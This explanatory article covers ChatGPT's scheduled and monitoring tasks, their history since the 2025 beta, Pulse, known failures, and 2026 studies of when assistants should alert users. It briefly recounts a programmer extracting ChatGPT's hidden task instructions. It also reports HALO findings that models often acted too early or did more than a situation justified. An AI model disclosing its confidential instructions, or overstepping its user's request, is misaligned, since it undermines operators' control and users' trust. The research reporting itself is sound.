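# Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT and the hub added in June 2026

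## What OpenAI launched in June 2026 and what came before it

Scheduled tasks are instructions that a user saves in ChatGPT to run later without the user sending another message. A task might be a reminder that a passport is about to expire, a news summary every weekday at nine, or a recurring check on whether a parcel has arrived. On 17 June 2026, OpenAI added a page for these tasks, labelled "Scheduled", to the sidebar of ChatGPT's website and mobile apps.

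According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the hub lists a user's active tasks, shows when each will next run, and has controls to pause, resume, edit or delete them. Users who don't need an exact time can choose a window, such as morning, afternoon or evening. Monitoring tasks, which check something repeatedly, can search the web and the user's connected apps, and they notify the user only when they find something worth reporting. OpenAI also said that all tasks were now "faster and more reliable". Tasks can run at most once an hour, and a task left unattended for long enough may pause automatically.

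At first, only paying subscribers got the update. The release notes listed the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and OpenAI's post on X, reproduced in Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026), added the cheaper Go plan. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool* that free accounts gained a smaller version on 25 August 2026.

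### Prompts, plans and connected apps

A prompt is the text a user sends to a chatbot, from a one-line question to a page of instructions. A scheduled task is essentially a saved prompt that runs at a set time.

A plan is the tier of ChatGPT account that a person or organisation holds. Besides the Free plan, there is a cheap subscription called Go, and Plus and Pro, which cost more and allow more use. By autumn 2026, Pro cost from $100 to $500 a month. Companies and schools buy Business, Enterprise or Edu plans, and their administrators can restrict what members do.

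A connected app is an outside service, such as Gmail or the workplace messaging program Slack, that the user has allowed ChatGPT to read or act in. OpenAI called these links connectors until December 2025. Its newer documents often use the term "plugin". A plugin can include a connected app, according to *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Connecting an app does not by itself create a task.

A chatbot that only answers messages cannot send reminders, because its language model runs only when a message comes in and stops once it has replied. If someone types "remind me at six" into such a system, it may promise to do so and then send nothing. To send the reminder, a separate piece of software has to store the request, track the time, and at six start the model with the stored text as if the user had just sent it. Watching a web page or an inbox for changes works the same way, except that the software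 starts the model repeatedly and the model checks the page or inbox afresh on each run. TechRadar's *I just tried ChatGPT's new 'Scheduled Tasks' feature* described the limit from the user's side, noting that however sophisticated the assistant is, the user still has to remember to ask.

### Scheduling was seventeen months old

OpenAI had built task scheduling into ChatGPT well before June 2026, but much of the press reported it as new. In 9to5Mac, Hall's *OpenAI launches scheduled tasks in ChatGPT, details here* announced a "new scheduled tasks feature" and a "new ability". In Android Authority, Sood's (2026) *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day* led with the news that ChatGPT "can now schedule one-time and recurring tasks". The TechRadar review also called the feature new. These accounts are useful on what the product did in June 2026, but they are wrong about when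 scheduling began. TechRepublic had reported it on 15 January 2025 in Crouse's (2025) *ChatGPT Can Now Schedule Tasks in Advance*.

OpenAI's own wording made the June 2026 release easy to mistake for a new feature. Its release notes for 14 January 2025 and 17 June 2026 have the same heading, "Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT", and the later entry mentions that it is an update only after a description of what such tasks are for. Engadget's reporter was more careful, admitting to never having thought of asking the chatbot to do something in the future and supposing that most readers hadn't either. *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub* (Tarre, 2026) and The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant* also present the release as an expansion of an existing feature.

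OpenAI released scheduled tasks in January 2025 as a beta, an unfinished version it was still refining, for subscribers to Plus, Pro and Team (a workplace plan of the time). It wrote that everyone else would get the feature "eventually", and they got it nineteen months later. To set up a task, a subscriber picked "4o with scheduled tasks" from ChatGPT's menu of models (GPT-4o was then one of OpenAI's models) and typed the request in ordinary words. OpenAI's sample requests, which Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Tasks to ChatGPT in Beta* reprinted, included a weather report at seven every morning, a Friday list of weekend activities that took account of the forecast, and a knock-knock joke for the children at six each evening. Results arrived by email or phone notification, according to Dyos (2025), in *You can now schedule ChatGPT to perform actions in the future*.

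An account could have up to ten active tasks at once. Subscribers could create them on the website, in the desktop app or on a phone, but could see them all together only on the website, on a screen opened from the profile menu. Crouse was unsure how much this added, since calendars and phone assistants already sent reminders, used less energy and had no language model to introduce mistakes. But a calendar could not write something new at a scheduled time, and most of OpenAI's examples involved doing this.

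*ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks* (Willison, 2025) shows how the beta turned a sentence into a timed job. Willison, a programmer, got ChatGPT to print the hidden instructions that OpenAI had given the model for handling tasks. They required the model to fill in a title, a prompt and a schedule. The prompt had to restate the request as though the user were making it at that moment, without any mention of timing. The timing went into the schedule, written in the notation that calendar programs use to exchange events. "Every morning" became a rule with a daily frequency and the hour set to nine. If the user named no time, the model had to guess one. The text came from the model and not from an OpenAI document, so it may contain a stray error, but it fits what users saw because it includes a reply for people who already have too many active tasks, which matches the cap of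 ten.

ChatGPT's scheduled tasks included a rough form of monitoring from the start. The same instructions provided for "conditional tasks", in which the model would check something regularly, under a prompt ending in words like "and notify me if so". They recommended weekly checks in most cases and more frequent ones for urgent matters. Data Phoenix's *The new Tasks beta lets ChatGPT users schedule reminders and recurring actions* pointed out that the beta could not search continuously in the background, so it could not tell a user the moment a video game went on sale. It also could not buy anything. The monitoring tasks of June 2026 still did not search continuously, but made periodic checks, at most one an hour. The new elements in OpenAI's June text are the search through connected apps and the commitment not to notify users when nothing relevant has changed.

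OpenAI kept promoting the feature in between. Its tutorial *Tasks* (2025), first published on 15 September 2025 and revised since, describes tasks as automated prompts that run once or on a schedule and deliver their results by push notification or email.

### Pulse

Ten days after that tutorial, OpenAI released Pulse, for which ChatGPT picked the subjects itself, whereas users decide what a scheduled task should do and when. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) gave two reasons for this approach: a chatbot that waits for questions is "limited by what you know to ask for", and it leaves every next step to the user.

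Each night, Pulse went through the user's past chats, their feedback and ChatGPT's memory (the details about a user that it keeps between conversations), then chose topics and researched them. In the morning, the user found a set of illustrated cards, five to ten a day according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025). Someone who had asked about urban gardening might get advice on which tomatoes suit a small space. News and trends also influenced the choice of topics, which could include subjects related to those the user had raised. Access to Gmail and Google Calendar was off by default, but users could turn it on. A card disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or replied to it.

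Users could steer Pulse to a degree with a thumbs up or down, or by using a "curate" button to make requests for the next day. OpenAI aimed to honour requests made before 10 p.m., but warned that some suggestions would miss the mark, such as tips for a project the user had already finished. In early tests with college students, many began to see the use of Pulse only once they started telling ChatGPT what they wanted from it. *ChatGPT develops a Pulse*, a Platformer column from the launch, agreed that language models would not remain a box to type in, but questioned how often people want one to contact them unprompted and described Pulse as one more feed to scroll. OpenAI had anticipated this complaint and said it had designed the cards to end so that people could get on with their day.

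Pulse launched on phones for Pro subscribers and reached the web in October 2025. OpenAI planned to extend it to Plus subscribers and eventually to everyone, but never did. The help page still listed only Pro users when the company withdrew Pulse.

On 17 December 2025, OpenAI moved the management of scheduled tasks into Pulse, where Pro subscribers could see, create and edit all their tasks. Other subscribers didn't have Pulse, and Tarre describes the controls before June 2026 as scattered between the notification settings and the menus of individual tasks. The Scheduled page then gave other paying customers roughly what Pro subscribers had had for six months. It helps Plus subscribers who had lost track of old reminders more than it helps Pro subscribers, for whom the improvement is modest.

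### Why OpenAI retired it

OpenAI announced the end of Pulse on the same day as the Scheduled page, but let Pro users keep Pulse for another 14 days, until 1 July 2026. OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT Pulse* explains the decision. It says the company learned that unprompted help is most useful when it is personal, leads to some action and lets the user steer. OpenAI also saw "strong engagement with tasks" after adding them to Pulse, and took this as a sign that people value a dedicated place for such work. The company said scheduled tasks would build on those lessons.

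The first reason matches what the students had reported nine months earlier. The second is harder to assess because the notice gives no figures for how many people set up tasks inside Pulse or how many read the cards. Any engagement OpenAI saw there came from Pro subscribers, since only they had the product. Subscribers to the most expensive individual plan are a poor guide to how Plus or free users will use a list of scheduled prompts. The notice also doesn't mention cost. Nightly research for each user must have been expensive, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether that played any part.

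Former Pulse users had to ask for a scheduled task to replace it. OpenAI suggested asking for daily suggestions based on past chats and emails, which would produce a digest each morning. Saved cards stayed in users' accounts as ordinary chats. The idea of an assistant that acts without being asked came back in a stronger form that September with dots, OpenAI's always-on agents.

### "Faster and more reliable"

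Anyone with an account can check that the Scheduled page opens, that a task can be set for "morning" instead of an exact time, and that tasks can be paused. Speed and reliability are harder to check, and OpenAI gave no measurements of them in its announcement. It didn't report the typical delay between the set time and the notification, the share of runs that fail, or comparable figures for the older version. OpenAI does publish such measurements for some features. Nine days later, in the same release notes, it reported that a new dictation model made at least 10% fewer word errors than its predecessor in the top languages it had tested.

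The Decoder and Tarre both attributed the claim to OpenAI, and there is no independent evidence for it. The TechRadar reviewer set up three tasks over about two days (a reminder to practise the saxophone, a daily idea for a game with a child, and a morning briefing) and got something useful from each. This is mild evidence that the system worked in June 2026. The review doesn't show whether tasks had become faster or failed less often, because it gives no delivery times and doesn't compare the system with the earlier version.

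## Reminders and recurring prompts

A reminder delivers a message the user set in advance, at a time the user chose. "Tell me at six to call the dentist" is a reminder, and would still be one if it repeated every six months, because the message stays the same. A recurring prompt, such as "Send me the five biggest technology stories every weekday at seven", is an instruction that ChatGPT carries out anew on each run, so the answer can change.

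The hidden instructions that Willison obtained from the January 2025 beta required the model to save a simple reminder as a prompt beginning "Tell me to" and a request that needed current information as a prompt beginning "Search for". OpenAI may have changed the wording since, but the two kinds of task still differ in the same way.

A recurring prompt can give different answers each time it runs, most obviously because the news or the inbox has changed. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so two runs on identical facts rarely match exactly. The model itself may change between runs. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.2 models from ChatGPT on 12 June 2026, moving existing conversations to GPT-5.5, and began replacing the standard chat models with GPT-6 in October. An unedited prompt saved in early June could have run on several models by November.

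Earlier results can affect later ones too, because a task keeps posting to the same chat. Android Authority's *I automated my day with ChatGPT Scheduled Tasks. Here's what's great* describes about a week of using the feature in June 2026. The reviewer asked for a French lesson every Monday at nine, and the second lesson concentrated on what the reviewer had got wrong in the first. But a recurring task doesn't always produce something new. In Tom's Guide's *I let ChatGPT Tasks schedule my day*, a reviewer of the beta asked for a daily joke and got only about five new ones in almost a month.

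Even a plain reminder can vary a little because the model writes the message when the task runs. The saxophone reminder in the TechRadar review included apparently unrequested links to songs the reviewer might learn.

### "Remind me to take an umbrella if it will rain"

This request contains the word "remind", but it isn't a reminder in the sense above. One test is whether the user could write the final message today, as they could with "Call the dentist". They couldn't write the umbrella message yet because it depends on a future forecast, which ChatGPT has to look up on each run before deciding what to say.

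A task that checks whether the user needs an umbrella requires new work on each run. It is a monitoring task if ChatGPT stays silent on dry days, but a recurring prompt if ChatGPT sends "no umbrella needed". The Android Authority reviewer tried something similar, a twice-weekly reminder to buy groceries that also checked the weather. On a clear morning ChatGPT sent a simple reminder, and when monsoon showers arrived it warned of high winds. This was a recurring prompt because ChatGPT sent a message whatever the weather.

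A user who wants to avoid getting wet might prefer a message every morning, whatever the forecast, because they would then know something had gone wrong if no message arrived. If the task only sends a message when rain is forecast, the lack of one could mean either dry weather or a failed run.

### From request to result

Users can create a task by selecting "New task" on the Scheduled page or by asking for one in a chat. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends the chat for more complicated jobs. The user runs the prompt once, corrects it until the result looks right, and then asks ChatGPT to repeat it. This trial run helps catch mistakes that would otherwise recur every time the task runs. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT compiles briefs for the day's meetings from Google Calendar and Gmail, and the user then asks for the same briefs every weekday at nine, "without sending messages or changing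 events".

ChatGPT sometimes adds a task that the user didn't request. According to OpenAI, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's Finances feature may add a "Weekly finances update" to the list, and the user can pause or delete it like any other task.

ChatGPT confirms a new task in the conversation. When the Android Authority reviewer asked it to check a share price every afternoon at four, a small tile appeared with the task's name, its frequency and a switch to pause it. The user can catch a misunderstanding about the time at this point. The beta's instructions required the model to explain any error from the scheduling software and forbade it to claim it had set up a task when it hadn't.

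The task then waits on OpenAI's servers, so the user can close the app or switch off the phone. But if a task needs files stored only on the user's computer, the computer must be on and the ChatGPT desktop app must be running.

At the scheduled time, ChatGPT carries out the instruction and posts the result in the chat. It can also send a push notification, an email or both, depending on the user's settings. Phones and browsers need separate permission to show notifications, and Sood warned at the launch that users may miss the alerts without it. The Scheduled page shows the latest result and the history of earlier runs. A "Run now" command in the task's menu starts an extra run immediately.

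Users can edit a task by replying in the chat or by using a side panel with fields for the time, repeat pattern and end date. The Android Authority reviewer moved the share-price check to five o'clock by asking in the chat. Pausing a task stops future runs but keeps the task for later. A one-time task completes after it runs, while a recurring task continues until its end date, if it has one, or until it is stopped. Paused, deleted and completed tasks don't count toward the account's active task limit.

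### Exact times, windows and time zones

Paying users can choose an exact time or a window, while free users can choose only a window. The Android Authority reviewer suggested, plausibly, that windows help OpenAI spread the load on its servers. OpenAI doesn't publish the hours each window covers, so windows suit tasks like a reading list better than time-sensitive reminders, such as one to catch a train. OpenAI also doesn't promise how close to an exact time a result will arrive.

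Recurring tasks can run at most once an hour on paid plans and once a day on the Free plan. The limit may have been looser before, as an early beta user in the forum thread *ChatGPT Tasks ("GPT-4o with Scheduled Tasks") Broken* mentioned a maximum of four runs an hour. Under the current limit, a single task can't remind someone to stretch every twenty minutes, but a one-time reminder in ten minutes should still work because it doesn't repeat. Event-triggered tasks, which start when something happens in a connected app, have a separate, higher limit.

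Each task also has a time zone, and the apps haven't always displayed it properly. In the forum thread *Scheduled Tasks issue (about timezone, chat windows, rrule setting......)*, from about August 2026, a user in Shanghai reported that the website showed the right time for a task set for 10:00 on weekday mornings, but the Windows desktop app showed about 03:07. The user had created the task at 11:07, which is 03:07 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so the app was probably displaying the creation time in UTC. This looks like a display fault and doesn't show that the task ran at the wrong hour. Anyone who sees a strange time in the desktop app can compare it with the next run on the website.

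### Automatic pauses

OpenAI hasn't published how long a task must be inactive before it pauses, or what counts as inactive. Before the June 2026 update, a user complained in the forum thread *Scheduled task paused automaticaly* that a daily website check kept stopping with the message "Too many unread executions", even though they opened the notification and read the result in the chat each day. The user wondered whether only views in the task panel counted. Another person replied that they expected scheduling to work like cron, the Unix program that runs jobs at set times until told to stop.

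The Android Authority reviewer took the current rule to apply to people who stop opening ChatGPT for a long time, and pointed out that a task might pause during a holiday. A pause does little harm when nobody is reading a daily digest, but it matters more for reminders, which people set up so that they can stop thinking about something. OpenAI's help article shows the editing panel with a recurring task for "Mom's Birthday", set never to end. The company doesn't explain whether the months between birthdays could count as inactivity.

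A task may also pause because it needs the user's approval for an action. Users can check for any of these pauses and resume the task on the Scheduled page.

### The chat behind the task

Deleting or archiving a task's chat pauses the task, so someone clearing out old conversations could switch off a reminder by accident. This is still an improvement on the beta, when the user who mentioned the four-run limit complained that deleting a chat broke its reminders and produced errors about a missing conversation. Deleting a task leaves its chat and past results in place.

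In October 2026, OpenAI introduced locked chats, which users open with a PIN or their device's authentication. Locked chats don't support tasks, so users have to delete any task attached to a chat, including a paused one, before locking it.

Keeping everything in one chat makes old results easy to find, but the conversation grows with every run. The Android Authority reviewer warned that the model may eventually lose track of its original instructions, especially if the user also chats a lot in the same thread. The review doesn't describe this happening, and a week was probably too short to see it.

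A task created in a project, ChatGPT's folder for related chats and files, can't open the project's files, so it can't summarise a spreadsheet uploaded there. Scheduled tasks don't support voice chats either. The Android Authority reviewer created one with a "quick voice prompt", but this was presumably dictation, which turns speech into a text prompt.

Tasks don't work with custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. This limit will soon matter less, because OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it planned to retire custom GPTs and help users move to plugins. The briefing that OpenAI suggested as a replacement for Pulse draws on past chats, so the reviewer went too far in describing a scheduled run as completely isolated from other conversations.

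### Sharing a task

Since 25 August 2026, users have been able to share a task through a link, and the link's contents are a good guide to what a task consists of. According to OpenAI, the link includes a snapshot of the task's title, instructions, schedule and original time zone, and sometimes the choice of model or mode. It leaves out the creator's name, chat history, past results, memories, custom instructions, attached files, and any data or login credentials from connected apps.

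The recipient can change the instructions and adjust the schedule to their time zone. ChatGPT then opens a new chat and creates a separate task there that uses the recipient's apps and permissions. An instruction like "continue with the plan we discussed" may work for the person who wrote it, but the recipient's new chat doesn't include that discussion.

Anyone with a link from a personal account can view the task. Only members of a company's or school's workspace can open links created in that workspace. Members of Business and Enterprise workspaces can open a link from a personal account, but can't schedule the task in their workspace.

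Anyone who opens the link can read the full instructions, and the title may appear in the link's preview. Pasting a link to "Take antidepressants at 8" into a group chat could reveal the title to people who never click it. OpenAI therefore advises users to keep health information, financial details, passwords and account numbers out of both the title and the instructions. A private detail removed from the original task stays in the shared snapshot until the creator opens the sharing window and selects "Copy link" again. Deleting the link stops anyone else from opening it, but copies people have already made remain in their accounts.

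### Late, missed and duplicate runs

Reports from the beta describe several reminder errors. The Tom's Guide reviewer wanted a reminder for a 3 p.m. coffee break but got the email at 3 a.m. A schedule with the hour set to 3 instead of 15 would produce that result. A dental appointment also overwrote the same reviewer's self-care task, and an instruction to tidy a kitchen drawer appeared in a task about exercise.

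On OpenAI's forum, the user who complained about deleted chats also found that regenerating ChatGPT's reply added another schedule instead of replacing the old one. In *Can't stop task on ChatGPT 4o with scheduled Tasks*, one person had spent weeks trying to cancel a daily update on Apple's share price. Another kept getting notifications from a task that had vanished from the list. In the thread *GPT-5.1*, also from before June 2026, a Plus subscriber wrote that tasks in a project didn't run on schedule at all.

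*How can scheduled tasks work if gpt doesnt know the time?* describes a user who had missed several appointment reminders and asked ChatGPT why. ChatGPT replied that it had no internal clock, gave a date that was days out, and recommended setting a reminder on the phone. The advice was sensible, but the explanation was doubtful, because the model doesn't have to keep time for a run to start. Its confusion about the date matters before that, when it converts a request into a schedule. Even then, the model could enter "in 15 minutes" as an interval in the beta, and ordinary code calculated the time.

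Reports from after the June update are more encouraging about punctuality. The Android Authority reviewer's first French lesson arrived on time, and a news briefing set for seven was ready when the reviewer woke up. The more worrying complaints are about tasks that start but can't reach a connected app. In *Scheduled task does not call the Gmail plugin*, kholodkid described a task meant to organise promotional emails at five every morning. A new version worked one day but failed the next, when ChatGPT replied that it needed live access to Gmail. "Run now" worked, which suggests that neither the prompt nor the Gmail connection was at fault.

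Another user in the thread saw the same pattern with Google Drive, spreadsheets and the project-management app Trello. On the failed runs, ChatGPT reported that it hadn't done the work. A third forum member had no trouble with a scheduled Gmail check, so the fault doesn't affect every account or every run.

A task can also appear to be missing when it isn't. In *macOS app doesn't sync Scheduled Tasks with Web and iPhone (26.715.72359)*, a user reported that a July 2026 version of the Mac app showed an incomplete or empty task list, while the website and iPhone app showed the tasks correctly.

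These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people are much more likely to post about a reminder that failed than one that worked, and OpenAI hasn't published the total number of runs. As a hypothetical example, if ChatGPT performed a million runs a day and one in 10,000 failed, there would be 100 failures a day, enough to produce regular forum complaints even though the system was very reliable. Good reviews are weak evidence too. If one run in twenty failed independently, a reviewer who watched ten runs would still have about a 60% chance of seeing no failures. The reports help identify what can go wrong, but they can't establish whether the June update made tasks more reliable.

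A calendar alarm can fail in far fewer ways than a ChatGPT reminder. The phone's clock can trigger it without a language model and usually without an internet connection. A ChatGPT reminder needs OpenAI's servers to start the run, a model to write the message and a notification to reach the user. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 30 July 2026, from about 6:20 to 7:47 a.m. Pacific time, it had too little computing capacity and some ChatGPT conversations failed. The company didn't mention scheduled tasks, so it is unclear whether any morning reminders also failed. The alarm is the safer choice for a flight or a dose of medicine, where the message never changes.

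## Tasks that watch for a change

ChatGPT can detect changes in two ways. In a monitoring task, it checks at intervals, which programmers call polling. In an event-triggered task, the model starts only after the connected app sends an alert. For example, Gmail alerts OpenAI's servers when a new email arrives.

The scheduled tasks that OpenAI released in June 2026 could detect a change only by checking at intervals. OpenAI added event-triggered tasks on 25 August 2026, but they work with few sources, so many things a user might want to watch, such as a price on a shop's website, still need a monitoring task.

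### What happens on each check

OpenAI's example of a monitoring task is tracking a package. The user types "Let me know when my package is delivered", and ChatGPT confirms that it will check Gmail every hour. The new task appears as "Package Delivery Watch" with the label "Monitoring". On each run, the model searches the inbox for news of the delivery and decides whether to notify the user. If it decides not to, the run ends and another starts an hour later.

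Often the model also needs the results of earlier runs. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to report any drop in the rent on a particular flat. If the rent is £1,400 on the first run and £1,350 on the ninth, the model can detect the drop only if it has the earlier figure. On the tenth run it also needs a record that it has already reported the drop, or the user will get the same alert every hour. OpenAI confirms that monitoring tasks can use information from previous runs, but it doesn't explain how they store it. The information is most likely stored in the chat that collects a task's results.

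Older models often failed at such comparisons. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 100 simulated monitoring jobs, some with a fixed target ("100 likes") and others with a relative one ("100 more likes"). In one set-up, GPT-4o, the model behind the original beta of scheduled tasks, succeeded on 50% of the fixed-target jobs and 23% of the relative ones. The newer GPT-5.4 succeeded on 64% and 77% respectively. Those jobs lasted ten minutes, though, and a ChatGPT task may have to retain a figure for weeks. Putting the starting figure in the instruction ("tell me if the rent falls below £1,400") removes that need.

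A monitoring task can also have an end condition, which tells it when to stop. The parcel task can stop after the delivery, and a rent task might stop when the listing disappears. Without an end condition, a task keeps running after it is no longer needed and keeps counting toward the active task limit.

If a task has an end condition, a false alert can also stop it. For example, if the model treats "out for delivery" as "delivered", the task ends and the user gets no alert when the parcel arrives. For anything important, it is safer to let the task continue after its first alert and delete it by hand.

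### How late an alert can be

A monitoring task detects a change only at its next check. The delay can be as long as the interval between checks, and it averages half that interval if the change is equally likely to happen at any moment. With hourly checks, the most frequent that ChatGPT allows, the average delay is 30 minutes and the longest is 60. With daily checks, the average is 12 hours and the longest is 24.

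Free accounts can schedule tasks only in broad windows, so their wait might be slightly longer. If "morning" meant any time from six to noon, runs at six on Monday and noon on Tuesday would be 30 hours apart.

The run also takes time. In tests by Maldaner and colleagues, GPT-5.4 watched a page almost continuously and typically reported an event 40 to 50 seconds after it happened. A ChatGPT run that has to search several websites may take longer. OpenAI publishes no figures, but a few minutes would add little to an average wait of half an hour.

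The delay matters most when a change doesn't last. If returned concert tickets go on sale and sell out again within 15 minutes, an hourly check has a one in four chance of running while they are available, and a daily check about 1%. Monitoring tasks suit changes that last, such as a published exam timetable or a new version of a contract.

Maldaner and colleagues mention ChatGPT's scheduled tasks when discussing products that run on a timetable. They write that fixed schedules "naturally degenerate into slow polling" because events can happen at any time. This is fair, though an hour's delay is acceptable for much everyday monitoring.

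### Who decides what is worth reporting

In its June announcement, OpenAI promised notifications "only when there is something worth reporting". Ordinary alert software follows a fixed rule, such as sending a message when a price falls below £50. In a ChatGPT monitoring task, a language model reads the page and judges whether it matches what the user meant. This lets it handle requests that a fixed rule can't, such as "tell me if the council says anything new about the school closure". It also means that the model can raise a false alarm or miss a change it should have reported.

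False alarms and missed alerts rarely do equal harm. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a method for deciding when an AI agent should speak, points out that false alarms reduce the user's trust and give them more to think about, while missed alerts deprive them of timely help. Its agent estimates how likely the user is to need help and to accept it. It speaks only if the likelihood of acceptance passes a threshold that depends on the likelihood of need and the harm each mistake would do.

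In a simpler version of this rule, let *p* be the probability that a relevant change has happened, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. The expected harm is *p* × *M* if the model stays silent and (1 − *p*) × *F* if it sends an alert, so it should send one when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). That threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 10% if missing a visa appointment is nine times as bad as reading a needless message.

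OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether ChatGPT uses a threshold like this, and the model can't take into account how serious a missed change would be unless the user mentions it. Adding "Tell me even if you aren't sure" is reasonable for a task about visa appointments but not for one about celebrity news.

A task may also stay silent because the model never saw the information. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) compared a language model's weather advice with real alerts from the US National Weather Service. Without access to the alerts, and under a neutral prompt, the model described conditions as calm or free of threat in 37.7% of cases where an official alert was active. With the alert data, it never did so in two sets of responses, one of 66 and one of 69. The paper recommends that assistants distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked" and tell the user which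 applies.

With monitoring tasks too, it matters whether a check failed or found nothing new. The forum user whose scheduled runs couldn't reach Gmail at least got a message saying so. A monitoring task that treated an unreachable inbox as an empty one would send nothing, and the user would assume there was no news. An instruction such as "if you can't open the page, notify me" should help, but not if the run never starts.

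### Why rare changes lead to false alarms

Even a fairly accurate monitoring task can send mostly false alerts, because so many of its checks happen when nothing has changed. The following figures are invented, because nobody has published ChatGPT's real error rates.

A task that runs every hour makes about 720 checks in a 30-day month. If two real changes occur, and the model detects a real change 90% of the time and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 718 checks, the user can expect 1.8 true alerts (2 × 0.9) and about 7.2 false ones (718 × 0.01). Only about one in five of the month's roughly nine alerts would be right.

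| Invented case | Checks a month | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, 1% false alarms | 720 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 20% |
| Hourly, 0.1% false alarms | 720 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 71% |
| Daily, 1% false alarms | 30 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 87% |

Checking once a day instead of once an hour removes most false alarms but raises the average delay from 30 minutes to 12 hours. That delay is acceptable for someone watching for a new edition of a textbook, but probably too long for someone waiting for a hospital appointment to open up.

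The calculation treats each check as independent and gives the model one chance to spot each change. But a change that stays on the page is checked again an hour later, and if the two checks were independent, the chance of catching it by the second would be 99%. False alarms may also come in runs, because if the model misreads a page at nine o'clock, it will probably misread it again at ten. A task that keeps a record of its earlier alerts should send only the first of these. Both effects would make real results better than the invented example, but when real changes are rare, the false alarm rate still has to be very low for most alerts to be right.

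### Writing a precise condition

The user can reduce false alarms by leaving the model less to judge. "Tell me if anything changes with flights to Lisbon" could trigger an alert every time a fare changes by a pound. A better version might read: "Tell me when a direct flight from Manchester to Lisbon on 3 May costs less than £90 with a cabin bag. Ignore flights with a stop. Include the price and a link. If you can't see the fares, say so." The model can check the route, date and price limit against the page. The link lets the user dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds.

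In the invented example, a condition that cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alerts from 20% to 71%. But a narrower condition can also miss real changes. For example, a website that lists fares without bags might never appear to meet the Lisbon condition, even when the total is below £90. If the narrower wording lowered detection from 90% to 80%, about 69% of alerts would still be correct, but the user would miss 20% of real changes instead of 10%.

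People often don't notice that a condition is vague. Maldaner and colleagues wrote a task that asked for an alert if any message mentioned failures in a website's payment system. Some of the background messages, which they had meant to be irrelevant, described an error on the checkout page. The researchers decided it was unclear whether this counted as a payment failure, so they replaced the messages. A ChatGPT user can't edit the incoming messages, but they can add "including any problem at checkout" to the instruction.

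It also helps to explain what an uneventful result looks like. In the weather study, one sentence on how to treat an empty list of alerts helped substantially when the prompt was otherwise bare, but made almost no difference in a longer prompt that already gave plenty of guidance.

### Experiments on when an assistant should speak up

No published experiment measures how well ChatGPT's monitoring tasks decide whether to notify the user. Three studies from 2026 tested OpenAI models on similar decisions, and SentinelBench is the closest match.

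Researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of Florida built working imitations of ten web applications, including an email service, a share-trading site and a calendar. In each task, a script changed the site over ten minutes while an agent watched through a browser. Most tasks included an event that the agent had to report or act on. In 20 of the 100 tasks, no such event happened, and the agent passed only if it was still waiting at the end.

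The researchers tested GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave each model one of two tools for waiting. The first was a sleep command that paused the agent for as many seconds as it chose. The second, "wait_for", monitored the page and had the model check whether each change met the condition.

With wait_for, GPT-5.4 correctly kept waiting in 95% of the tasks without an event, and it caught 92% of events in tasks that mainly required watching. With the sleep command, those figures fell to 70% and 76%. GPT-4o with the sleep command never gave a false report in the 20 tasks without an event, but it caught only 53% of the events in the watching tasks. A low false alarm rate therefore means little without the detection rate. Tasks that required action along the way, such as opening each conversation to look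 for an attachment, were harder. GPT-5.4 passed 50% of them with wait_for and 60% with sleep.

In many of GPT-5.4's failures with the sleep command, the agent gave up early and accurately reported that it had found nothing. When the researchers extended the tasks to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56 of the 100 tasks with sleep, at a median cost of $4.65 per task, and 69 with wait_for, at a median of $0.48.

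ChatGPT's scheduling software does the waiting between runs, so the model can't lose patience in this way. It could still make the equivalent mistake of sending a pointless "nothing yet" message. The tests give some reason to expect that a model like GPT-5.4 can recognise a clearly defined event most of the time. They don't give a false alarm rate per check to replace the invented 1%, because the researchers scored whole tasks, each with many checks of the page. Nearly all the conditions were also objective, such as a share price reaching $500. A request for "any urgent bug reports" would probably be harder.

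Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, studied assistants that get no request. They created 400 scenarios about fictional people, each with email, calendar, chat, contacts and a digital wallet. A model saw events up to a certain moment, could search the person's files and databases, and then either did nothing or took one step, such as sending a reminder or making a payment. Twenty people judged 8,000 responses from ten models, deciding whether each was acceptable and, if not, what was wrong.

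In 61.2% of the 3,575 responses the judges rejected, the model had acted too early or done more than the situation justified. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.9% of its responses accepted, and it did nothing in about 30% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did nothing in only 2.5% of cases, and the judges accepted 51.75% of its responses. This tendency to interrupt is relevant to ChatGPT because GPT-5.6 Luna was the default model for free and Go accounts from August 2026 until OpenAI moved them to GPT-6 Luna in October.

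The models in HALO had to guess what a person might need, while a monitoring task starts with a request, so the figures don't mean that half of ChatGPT's alerts were unwelcome during those months. The scenarios were also artificial, and the judges had similar backgrounds. Pei and colleagues warn that the results don't show how often such mistakes occur in everyday use. The study is more informative about vague tasks, such as "let me know about anything important in my inbox", which leave the model almost as much to guess.

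The judges accepted 59% of reminders when the model had read relevant files or records first, compared with 41% when it hadn't. The gap narrowed to about nine percentage points when the researchers compared reminders given at the same moments in the same scenarios. A task that names the page or folder to read may therefore produce better alerts than one that leaves the model to rely on an email's subject line.

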